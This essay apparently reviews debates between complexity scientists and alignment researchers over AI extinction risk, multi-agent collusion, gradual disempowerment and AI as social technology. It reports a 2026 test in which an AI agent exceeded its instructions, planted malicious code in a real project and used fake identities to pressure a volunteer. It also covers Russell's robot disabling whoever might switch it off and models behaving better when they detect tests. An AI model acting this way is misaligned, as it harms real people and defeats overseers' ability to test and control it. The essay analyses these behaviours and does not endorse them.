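*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, surveys what can go wrong when AI systems interact. It describes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, in which agents fail to work together although their goals are compatible; conflict, in which their goals clash; and collusion, in which they cooperate when people would rather they competed. It also lists seven risk factors: selection pressure, unequal information, network effects, unstable dynamics, problems of trust and commitment, weak security between agents, and emergent agency, in which a group acts as if it had goals or abilities that its members lack.

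One of the survey's cases of collusion is the German petrol market, where pricing software at rival stations could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the owners. Testing one station's software on its own would not reveal the problem, because high prices are profitable only if the rival keeps its prices high too. Wolpert and Tumer's difference rewards would not help much, since they are meant for systems in which one designer sets every agent's reward. The survey also draws on earlier engineering work on emergence, including a 2006 paper by the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul on emergent failures in software systems.

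In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind applied similar reasoning to general intelligence, suggesting that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent alone. A company can do things that none of its employees can, and market prices combine information that no single trader has. If general intelligence appears in this way, a laboratory could test every agent and find nothing alarming. For instance, one agent might look for weaknesses in a bank's software, another write code and a third move money, each for an apparently harmless reason. The researchers propose keeping such agents in controlled markets that record their transactions and track their reputations.

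They cite the technologist Eric Drexler, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit on groups as agents, and a 2019 paper that Ben Goertzel co-wrote. The last citation is a documented link to Goertzel, a writer on complexity whom early alignment researchers had mostly argued against.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether the patchwork will come first. OpenAI used a large group of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, but the agents were not independent specialists trading in a market, and most of its October results needed only one agent. A single system may therefore become very general before a network of narrower ones does. The risks of interaction would remain, because companies could still run many copies of that system.

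### Gradual disempowerment

Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could slowly remove this need, and that humanity could permanently lose control of its future as a result. This scenario doesn't require a sudden leap in AI ability or a hostile AI.

A government that gets 80 of its 100 units of revenue from taxes on people's work would lose 80% of its income in a general strike. If AI companies then paid another 300 units in tax, the same strike would cost it 80 units out of 400, or 20%. Nobody would be poorer, and the government could afford to be more generous, but it would have less reason to listen to the strikers.

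This loss can reinforce itself, because people with less influence are less able to defend the rules that keep them in important jobs. Institutions then replace more of them, and their influence falls again. Changes in one part of society can also spread to others, for example when companies that no longer need many workers use their profits to influence politics. As with the neutrons in Fermi's pile, the process dies out if each loss of influence causes a smaller one, and otherwise continues until something else stops it. Nobody has measured how strong this feedback is in a society.

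Feedback of this kind is a standard idea in complexity science, but the work Kulveit and colleagues say they generalise comes from outside that field. They name the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, and a group led by Levin Brinkmann that studied how machines affect culture.

Institutions sometimes look after people they don't need. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight. Pensioners do vote, though, and the officials and soldiers who would have to enforce a decision to ignore an election are still human. Ownership offers some protection too, since people who lost their wages could live on the profits of AI, but only if ownership is widespread and governments keep respecting it.

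Loyal AI advisers could also warn people about what was happening. Warnings alone would not be enough, because a company that on principle kept its human staff might lose business to one that did not. People would have to act together, through laws or treaties, while they still had the influence to do so.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. A war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could stall this progress. This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable, though a pause would help only if people used it to secure their position.

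Dependence might also lead to a kind of merger. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg, whose affiliations include the Santa Fe Institute, compare a possible union of humans and AI with the origin of complex cells. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes people's growing reliance on AI as an early sign of such a union, and says the result will depend on how societies govern it. The comparison is somewhat worrying because the bacteria that became mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, lost most of their genes and can no longer survive alone.

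## From 2023: The public dispute over extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the best-known AI researchers signed it. Several people from complexity science and artificial life thought this danger was far-fetched even if machines became very capable. Melanie Mitchell had been arguing this in public since 2019.

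### Would a superintelligent machine know better?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines a superintelligent climate control system that is given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level and decides to do it by killing everyone. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, answered that such a machine would lack common sense, so it could not be generally intelligent. She expected a truly intelligent machine to develop its goals by living in human society, as people do, and its values and social judgment to restrain how it pursued them. She also thought such machines were many decades away, if not centuries. That estimate now looks much too long.

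In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, published in Quanta Magazine in December 2022, Mitchell traced the disagreement to Russell's definition of intelligence. Russell calls an entity intelligent, roughly, if it chooses actions that it expects to achieve its objectives. Mitchell argued that anyone who accepts this definition, and thinks people can give such an entity any goal they like, will end up as worried as Russell. She found nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that intelligence can be separated from goals in this way.

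Russell and Mitchell had already debated the question on a podcast, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in February 2021 in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*. Russell relied on the orthogonality thesis and on the difficulty of putting everything people mean by "good" into one objective. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on the episode, suggests that by "intelligent" Russell meant able to steer the future towards many kinds of goal, while Mitchell meant something closer to helpful. If that is right, Mitchell's argument implies that Russell's machine should not be called intelligent, but gives no reason to think it would be any safer.

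Part of her argument, though, is about causes rather than words. She told Harris (2021), in *Existential risk from AI*, that she would bet against any machine reaching human-level intelligence without growing up in a human culture. Harris took her to mean that such a machine would pick up ethics as it grew up. He asked about Hitler, and she replied that even sociopaths have emotions and grow up among other people, though they can cause great damage. Her reply weakens her case, because it means a human upbringing is not a reliable safeguard even for humans.

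Harris also raised a subtler version of Russell's worry, that people, like King Midas, might get exactly what they asked for, but in a way that caused harm they could not easily foresee. Mitchell called this a good counter-argument and gave the example of Bitcoin, whose inventors may not have foreseen how much energy it would use. But she was more afraid of machines with no real intelligence and too much autonomy.

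By late 2024 she had narrowed her argument. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 6*, she doubted that a machine with a superhuman understanding of people would solve a problem for them in a way "that it knows humans would not support". She knew the usual reply, that the machine would know but not care, which Rob Bensinger had given Richard Loosemore in 2013. She didn't think intelligence worked like that, though she said it was all speculation. The remaining question, whether a system that can tell what people would object to will avoid doing it, is a factual one.

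Mitchell's 2019 article also used Douglas Hofstadter's old guess, from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that a thinking computer might be unable to add fast because its thoughts would have no access to its own circuits, just as people cannot load a grocery bill into their neurons. This described LLMs surprisingly well, as the bad arithmetic in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market showed. But this weakness matters little for safety, since an LLM with access to a computer can write a program to do the sum.

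### The ecological argument

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues replied to the May statement with an argument from ecology. They argued that intelligence does not decide whether one species wipes out another, although people often assume that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, land plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

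Richards and colleagues wrote that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or altering the climate or the conditions it lives in. None of these applies to AI at present. People supply AI systems with electricity, chips and networks, and the systems could not maintain themselves without people. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and protect humanity because it needs people, much as people need the plants that make oxygen. The researchers therefore thought mutual dependence far more likely than competition.

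The plants are an awkward example for them, because an alignment researcher could use the same example to show that extinction can be a side effect of something else, without any hostility toward the animals killed. The argument from dependence also holds only while the dependence lasts. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, when farms and cities could not work without them, and about 3 million by 1960. A machine that could plan ahead might cooperate only as long as it needed people, as in Jacob Steinhardt's story of a system that behaves well until its release.

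Richards and colleagues accepted that the situation would be different in a fully automated economy. Before people became unnecessary, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. They also predicted that robotics would not keep up with software, and as of 2026 it has not. The checkpoints are the most useful part of the essay because anyone can watch for them, but people also have to be willing to stop automating when they reach one. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes companies that keep automating because their rivals do, and the ecological argument doesn't rule this out.

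### Machines without needs

Inman Harvey, who helped found evolutionary robotics at the University of Sussex, made a simpler argument in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2024. He observed that deep learning owes a good deal to cybernetics and artificial life, but that engineers still use it to make tools. He argued that motives come from the needs a living thing must meet to survive, so a tool, which has no needs, has no motives. Because robots "could not care less", he thought the people using them would be entirely to blame for any terrible things the robots did.

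Zador (2019), in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, an article he wrote with Yann LeCun, had reached a similar conclusion from evolution. AI never had to struggle to survive, so it never acquired a survival instinct. Russell answered them on Facebook with a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, there is a probability q that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can prevent this by disabling that person, at a cost of c. Its expected rewards are

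leave the person alone: 1 − q

disable the person: 1 − c

so it will disable the person whenever c is less than q. If the designers forgot to attach any cost, c is 0 and the slightest risk of interruption is enough. The robot needs no fear of death and no wish for power.

LeCun replied that the robot's interest in survival ends once the coffee arrives, and that only very foolish designers would leave out the safeguards. He is right in this example, because the robot leaves people alone if q is 1% and the designers set c at 0.5. But designers have to think of each harm or find a general way to describe harm, and the digital evolution cases showed that competent people can leave something out.

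Harvey's argument therefore fails as a general reassurance, since a machine can have a reason to protect itself without having needs. It does give grounds for preferring machines with short, limited tasks. But it would not apply to a machine with needs of its own, which some researchers in Harvey's own field, artificial life, want to build.

### The Munk Debate

At a debate in a Toronto concert hall on 22 June 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, defended the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Mitchell and LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it.

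According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the recording, Tegmark described three dangers. A superhuman machine might have goals that differ from ours, a malicious person might use an obedient one, or competition might push companies and armies to hand their decisions to machines. Bengio added that people could lose control of their future without dying out. He had once thought superhuman AI was a long way off, but changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

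LeCun agreed that superhuman machines were coming. He expected engineers to build them gradually, starting with something about as clever as a mouse. They would check that each version behaved safely before building a cleverer one, just as they had learned over decades to make jet engines safe. Tegmark objected that repeated refinement is a poor method when the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again. He also asked how LeCun would stop someone from giving an obedient machine a harmful goal.

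Mitchell thought the prospect of extinction was unfounded speculation. She repeated that a machine without common sense could not be smarter than people in every way. She also argued that terrorists can already find out how to make weapons, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from disinformation and lost jobs.

The two opponents of the motion thus disagreed about whether superhuman AI was coming soon. LeCun's position is also closer to the motion than it sounds, because engineers only need to make something safe if it could otherwise be dangerous.

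A supporter of the motion, von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of

8,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 80 lives

whereas a 10% risk, which von Wendt took to be Tegmark's minimum, gives 800 million. Richards and colleagues compared such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. The comparison does not fit here, because the penalty is finite and nobody on Tegmark's side thought the probability was tiny. But the sum only shows how much depends on the probability, and neither side had a good way to measure it.

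Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. The first result was 61% to 39%, later corrected to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against the motion and a win for Mitchell and LeCun.

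This is very weak evidence that they persuaded anyone. Even if 1,000 people had replied and were a random sample of the audience, the margin of error would have been about three points, as large as the swing. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but 3% is the net change, which would be the same if 13% had moved one way and 10% the other.

### Hofstadter changes his mind

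About a week after the debate, the podcast *Game Thinking* released an interview in which Hofstadter, Mitchell's former supervisor, said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing.

Hofstadter had never thought machine intelligence was impossible. On his account of minds, silicon parts could in principle do as well as neurons. But he believed human thought was so intricate that machines would not match it for a very long time. He also believed that machines could not acquire human abilities one at a time. In 1979 he guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent, in which case it might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

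Deep Blue, which could do almost nothing but play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. At about that time, a program by the composer David Cope wrote pieces in the style of Chopin that fooled listeners at a music school, including some teachers. Hofstadter was appalled. Mitchell opens her 2019 book with a 2014 meeting at Google, organised by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, where Hofstadter told puzzled engineers that he was terrified. He feared that the things he valued most in human minds would turn out to be easy to mechanise, not that machines would kill people.

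Even so, Hofstadter was still dismissing language models in June 2022. He and a colleague, David Bender, asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter wrote in The Economist that the model was "cluelessly clueless", because it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

A year later, he said that machines he had expected in the remote future seemed to be arriving. He had changed his mind after a series of achievements he once thought out of reach, first chess, then Go, then translation, then sensible answers to hard questions. He now thought AI would soon leave people far behind and might become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He thought AI could conceivably destroy humanity, but did not say this was likely. He said he thought about it every day and found it depressing.

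He had spent his career arguing that thought depends on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back on itself, but signals in a language model pass through the layers in one direction only. It bothered him that he could not see how thinking could come out of that, and he concluded that he had been naive. He may have conceded too much, because a language model does have a loop, which runs through the text. The model adds each word it produces to the text it reads before choosing the next. Reasoning models, which appeared the following year, depend heavily on this loop.

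He had changed his mind about where the technology was going, but he still did not admire its prose. In July 2023 he published an essay in The Atlantic about GPT-4's attempt to explain, in his voice, why he wrote his book. He thought it sounded nothing like him.

His testimony is limited evidence about extinction, because he offered no new account of how a machine would harm people, and his fear owed a lot to the feeling that human beings had been diminished. It is better evidence about capability, because he had held a definite theory of what would be hard for machines and gave it up when it kept failing. Mitchell had learned much of that theory from him, but she looked at the same machines and was not convinced that humanity was in danger.

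### Wolfram and computational irreducibility

In November 2024 Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram discussed the danger for about four hours on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Wolfram, who founded the centre in Illinois where Stephen Omohundro worked, pressed Yudkowsky on what it means for a machine to want something. He also relied on computational irreducibility, an idea he has promoted since the 1980s. A process is irreducible if there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to work through all its steps.

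Two of Wolfram's cellular automata show the difference. Each is a row of cells that are on (1) or off (0), starting with a single cell on. Under Rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. There is a formula for the result, so anyone can say at once that after 1,024 steps exactly two cells will be on, each 1,024 places from the start. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated:

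new cell = left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour)

Here OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. The middle cell then takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, with no obvious pattern. Wolfram knew of no shortcut for computing the millionth value, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether one exists.

In a March 2023 essay, Wolfram drew a fairly calm conclusion about AI. He argued that restricting machines to behavior people can always foresee would mean giving up most of what makes computation powerful. A powerful AI will therefore surprise people, he reasoned, and no list of rules can exclude every bad surprise. He compared this to living with nature, which also runs on processes that people can neither fully predict nor control.

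The same premise can support the opposite conclusion. If nobody can certify beforehand that a machine is safe, that is a reason not to build one that could kill everyone. The comparison with nature is not very reassuring either, since natural processes have wiped out most of the species that ever lived. An advanced AI might also search for weak points in the defences against it, which a storm does not do.

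Irreducibility cannot settle which conclusion is right, because it concerns how hard the details are to predict, not whether they will be harmful. A process with unpredictable details may still have a predictable outcome. Yudkowsky's usual example is a strong chess program, which he can predict will beat him without knowing what moves it will play. Predicting the outcome without the details is coarse-graining, which also works for Vicsek's flock. It supports the pessimist's conclusion only if the machine has a goal that conflicts with ours, as a chess opponent does by design. Engineers might also be able to use it to show that a particular machine will stay within certain limits.

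### How the two camps saw each other

Mitchell wrote in her Quanta Magazine essay that, to many outsiders, AI alignment looks something like a religion, with "revered leaders, unquestioned doctrine and devoted disciples". In support, she cited Scott Aaronson, who had jokingly divided people worried about AI into an Orthodox branch, which worries almost entirely about AI deceiving and destroying people, and a Reform branch, which worries at least as much about bad people using AI as a weapon. In 2019 she had called Russell, Nick Bostrom and their allies the "superintelligentsia". Richards and colleagues also wrote of "pseudo-religious fervor".

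We can learn something about manners from the comparison, but very little about whether the arguments are sound. Readers of LessWrong, the website that Yudkowsky founded, have also questioned the doctrine. In the comments on von Wendt's report on the Munk Debate, one argued that the orthogonality thesis is almost certainly true but is almost no help in judging how likely a disaster is, because it is only a claim about what is possible. Another called the forum an echo chamber.

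The other side could be just as dismissive. Von Wendt admitted to being heavily biased, and had expected an easy win over Mitchell and LeCun, whom he had not taken very seriously. He wrote that neither seemed very familiar with instrumental goals or the orthogonality thesis, but Mitchell had explained both in her Quanta essay six months earlier, quoting Bostrom. Mitchell did not always read her opponents carefully either. She told Harris that she had not noticed the subtler, Midas-like version of the argument in Russell's work, although King Midas is one of the main examples in his book.

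Some of this distance comes from where people work and what they read. Mitchell's colleagues at Santa Fe include psychologists and neuroscientists, who study minds in which goals and knowledge develop together. Alignment researchers learned to think about agents from economics and decision theory, where a goal is a separate term in an equation. Each group tends to find the other's starting point so strange that it suspects the other isn't serious.

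### A model that knew and attacked anyway

A case that bears directly on Mitchell's argument arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could hack, with internet access on and some safety filters off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The technical report, which Willison quotes, covers 122 attempts at two hacking exercises and lists 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports.

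In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its exercise with a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that the target relies on. It opened an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, and submitted the malicious code to a real project. It then invented other people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. "I don’t think your warning is fair," it wrote to the volunteer, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

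In August, AISI was unsure how far the model had realised that these people were real. This left an obvious defence of Mitchell's argument. If the model thought the volunteer was a character in an exercise, it had made a factual mistake that a more intelligent system might have avoided.

AISI examined this in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. When researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. But when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. The model could use this information in its forecast, P in the notation of decision theory, but the information did not change its choice. Bensinger had said this could happen, and Mitchell had doubted it.

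The result has other possible explanations. The model may not have believed what the researchers told it, since a test can easily include a false claim that everything in it is real. Its correct answer to a separate question also does not prove that it was weighing the harm while it worked. People, too, can recognise that something is wrong in the abstract and still talk themselves into it under pressure to finish a job. In its study of other security incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness, and could not identify a single root cause. If these tendencies explain the result, better training might correct them. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased over time across its released models.

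Mitchell could also reply that Mythos 5 is not intelligent in her sense, because an intelligent system would have acted on what it knew. That reply would make her claim true by definition, and the claim would not show that the systems companies build are safe. Her other worry, about giving autonomy to machines that lack good judgment, fits the incident well.

It is also unclear whether the problem is going away. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they more often said they were being tested. They may have better judgment, or they may behave better when they detect a test, as Charles Ofria's digital organisms did.

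The incident is still a long way from extinction. In nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model went beyond its instructions in a way that affected real people, so this was not an isolated event. But it was trying to finish an exercise that called for hacking, and the attack failed because the project rejected its code. Nothing in the published findings suggests that it wanted to survive or gain power for its own sake. To threaten humanity, a system would have to pursue a harmful aim for a long time and overcome organised opposition. The July runs do not test for either, but they make it unsafe to assume that a machine will hold back from harming people simply because it understands that they would be harmed.

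## From 2023: AI as a social technology, a society of agents or a partner

Several researchers with ties to the Santa Fe Institute reject the idea of AI as a single machine with a mind of its own, which both sides of the argument about extinction mostly shared. Some put large models in the same category as markets and libraries, while others expect intelligence to come from societies of agents, or from people and machines merging into something new.

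### Markets, bureaucracies and library catalogues

In June 2023 Cosma Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote an essay for The Economist about shoggoths, monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories that began as artificial servants and turned on their makers. AI researchers had been joking that an LLM was a shoggoth in a smiling mask. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people had lived among such monsters for centuries and called them markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi had made a similar point in 2010.

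Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) made this into a theory in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in Science. Shalizi was again a co-author, with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. One of their examples is the price of flour, which rises when a harvest fails, so that bakers use less flour without having to know anything about the harvest. The price is a coarse-graining of the whole grain trade, and a "lossy" one, because nobody can work back from it to all the details. An LLM similarly compresses more writing than anyone could read, and it lets people rearrange what it has compressed. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect getting help from thousands of earlier applicants.

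If this is right, models should work best in situations that are common in their training data and worst in new ones, which could make culture more uniform. Scaling would not turn them into intelligent agents. The companies that own the models would probably come into conflict with the people whose writing the models learned from, much as publishers do with writers. Societies would also need new institutions to limit the damage, as they needed libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks.

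In May 2026, Shalizi and Farrell returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*. They stressed that coarse-grainings create winners and losers, and gave an example from the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Suppose wheat with at most 5% dirt earns the top price. One farmer brings wheat with 2% dirt, and another brings the same amount with 8%. The owner of the grain elevator pays the second farmer less, mixes the two loads, and sells all of it at the top price, because the mixture has exactly 5% dirt. Farmers felt that this system robbed them but found it hard to explain how. People who lose out because of an LLM's categories may find it even harder to explain their losses, since nobody fully knows what those categories are.

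Farrell and Shalizi also criticise the idea that a very capable AI could replace a bureaucracy. That idea assumes that officials only carry out their leader's orders, and do it badly, but officials often have to choose between aims that can't be measured on a common scale. During the Depression, for example, the US Work Projects Administration had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. A better optimiser doesn't help until somebody decides what to optimise. Alignment researchers have the same trouble writing down U, but they usually treat it as a technical problem, while Farrell and Shalizi consider it a political one.

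Farrell and Shalizi expect subordinates to game LLMs too. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, and some officials responded by manipulating the statistics. If leaders relied on an LLM's reports instead, officials could plant flattering documents for it to read. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies that use LLMs will be harder to control than either critics fear or enthusiasts hope.

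### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion from a different comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they liken AI to electricity. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power, because at first their owners replaced the steam engine but kept the old layout. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations adapt far more slowly than laboratories invent. In his talk *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell describes a lively debate between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years.

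Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a machine could cause a catastrophe by taking its instructions too literally. They argue that it would have to perform well in less important jobs before anyone gave it an important one, and that such a fault would show there. This is a sensible description of how careful organisations buy software. Such vetting would not have prevented the attack by Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, because that happened during a test. The argument also assumes that a system behaves in important jobs as it did in minor ones.

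David Krakauer has made a related case for regulating AI by precedent. On The Jim Rutt Show, some time after the release of GPT-4, he said that deaths per mile driven in the United States had fallen by about 95% in a century, thanks to modest measures such as seat belts, traffic lights and driving tests. He thought the drastic proposals for AI ignored this kind of evidence. His host, Jim Rutt, replied that AI develops much faster than cars did, and that almost anyone can afford to adapt a small model. The precedent is also limited because people learned how to make cars safe from a very large number of fatal accidents, which is possible only if each accident leaves enough people alive to learn from it.

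### When the library acts

Mythos 5 opened accounts under false names and put pressure on a volunteer, which a library catalogue does not do. Agents like this are the most obvious difficulty for the comparison between AI and cultural technologies.

Farrell and colleagues had listed what an intelligent agent can do: perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence arrives, and design new goals. In 2025 they thought all AI systems were very far from this. Eighteen months later, GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules, controls and aims of games it had never seen. It could therefore do most of what they listed, though not design new goals, and only in small, predictable worlds. The article describes a chatbot of early 2025 much better than an agent of late 2026, but its narrower claim about scaling may still stand, because developers had also changed how they trained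 the models and what the models could remember.

Farrell took a different view in an August 2025 post that *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes. He granted that the models had improved but noted that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had begun to play down talk of general intelligence. Altman's choice of what to talk about is poor evidence of what the models can do.

The prediction that AI systems are least accurate when a case is entirely new has a mixed record. In 2026 they solved mathematical problems whose solutions could not have been in their training data, which is hard to reconcile with that prediction. On the other hand, Farrell and colleagues had hoped that models would find connections across human knowledge that no single person could see, and Roman Sauer's trick, which appeared in the solutions to two distant problems, seems to be such a connection.

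A bureaucracy is a better comparison for AI than a library is, because a bureaucracy also acts, sometimes in ways that none of its officials want. But the comparison is not reassuring, and a bureaucracy at least acts through people who can refuse.

Melanie Mitchell has explained why it matters in practice whether LLMs are compared to minds or to libraries. In a book review for the TLS (2025), she observed that a mind that reads a book and thinks about it does not infringe copyright, while a library that hosts pirated copies does. It would also be strange to say that the Library of Congress "knows" more than any person, though people readily say this of LLMs. She was not persuaded that such words apply to LLMs. A court could also decide that an LLM is partly like a mind and partly like a library.

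### Tools that teach and tools that replace

Krakauer is more concerned with how a machine affects its users' abilities than with what the machine is. In a 2016 essay in Nautilus, he divided the tools people think with into two kinds, according to how well people manage once the tool is taken away. Expert abacus users can calculate on an imagined abacus, so the real one has taught them something. He calls such tools complementary, and his other examples include maps and slide rules. Someone who has always followed a satellite navigation system is no better at finding the way without it than before, and may be worse. Krakauer calls these tools competitive, and he put machine learning among them.

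He wrote that he feared "an aggressive App" that takes over people's decisions one at a time, not HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. By September 2025 he was arguing that LLMs are a more immediate threat to people's ability to think than to human survival, according to The Generalist's *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025).

Few people miss knowing how to use a slide rule, but losing a skill matters more if the tool that replaces it might fail, or if people need the skill to check the tool's work. Someone who has forgotten how to program can't tell whether an agent's code is safe. So Krakauer's worry, which he presents as an alternative to the fear of powerful AI, makes that fear somewhat more reasonable. His two kinds of tool are also less distinct than his examples suggest, because the same LLM is complementary when it questions a student about an essay and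 competitive when it writes the essay.

### Life from random programs

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google and co-wrote the ecological argument against extinction, thinks that intelligence is collective at every level. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) looked for the beginnings of cooperation in a very simple setting. They started with noise rather than a handwritten self-copying program like the one Thomas Ray had used to start Tierra.

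Their computer fills 131,072 short tapes with 64 random bytes each. Ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, which move two heads along the tape, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or mark the ends of a loop. The other bytes do nothing, so a random tape has an average of 2.5 instructions (64 × 10 / 256). In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs tapes at random, joins each pair end to end, and runs the result as one program. The program can overwrite any part of the joined tape, including its own instructions. The computer then cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the "soup" of tapes. In most runs it also changes a few bytes at random. It does not score the tapes or reward copying.

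Sometimes a tape arises that copies itself over whatever it meets:

S + F → S + S

Here S is the self-replicator and F is its partner, which the researchers call "food". In one example, a loop copies a byte, moves the reading head right and the writing head left, and repeats. The copy is written backwards but still works because the program is a palindrome. If the replicators doubled every round, one could fill the soup in 17 rounds.

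To detect a takeover, the researchers used

complexity = entropy of single bytes − compressed size per byte

with both terms in bits. Entropy measures how evenly the soup uses the different bytes. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits and do not compress, so their complexity is close to zero. A soup full of copies compresses to almost nothing, so its complexity is high.

Replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in about 40% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers planted a working replicator, 22% of runs ended in a takeover within 128 epochs. Without one, only three of 1,000 runs did, so replicators were rarely present at the start. Takeovers did not require random mutation, since about half the runs produced one with no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

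The result depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, no replicator appeared after billions of executions, although planted ones spread well. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance.

Two years later, two of the same researchers and three new colleagues corrected the first study's conclusion about how replicators arise. That study could detect a replicator only after it had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that tests each tape directly and used it to compare interaction with pure chance.

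| How the programs arise | Programs tested, on average, before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Tapes modify themselves and each other | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting tapes write | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful byte added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction is about six times as effective as uniform random search at producing self-replicators, but random search is much more effective than interaction when the proportions of the bytes are adjusted. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza, a pioneer of evolved programs, had also found self-replicators by random search. Knierim and colleagues then prevented tapes from combining pieces of code into longer ones. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took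 over.

The experiment still shows that self-copying can begin without a designer or a goal, at least in a suitable language, but it is no longer good evidence that cooperation or merging creates something new. A replicator in this soup needs other programs in order to spread, but mainly as space to overwrite.

### Debates inside a model

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), including Agüera y Arcas and Evans, looked for collective intelligence inside a single LLM. They gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and to DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base, and used another LLM to analyse the written reasoning. Even when the two models' outputs were of similar length, R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers, and it changed perspective more often. In one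 creative writing task, the LLM doing the analysis identified seven voices, including one that repeatedly objected to changes in the meaning.

The researchers also tried to change the behaviour directly. In a smaller model, they found a pattern of internal activity that usually goes with surprise in conversation, as when someone says "Oh!". They amplified it while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they suppressed the pattern instead, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

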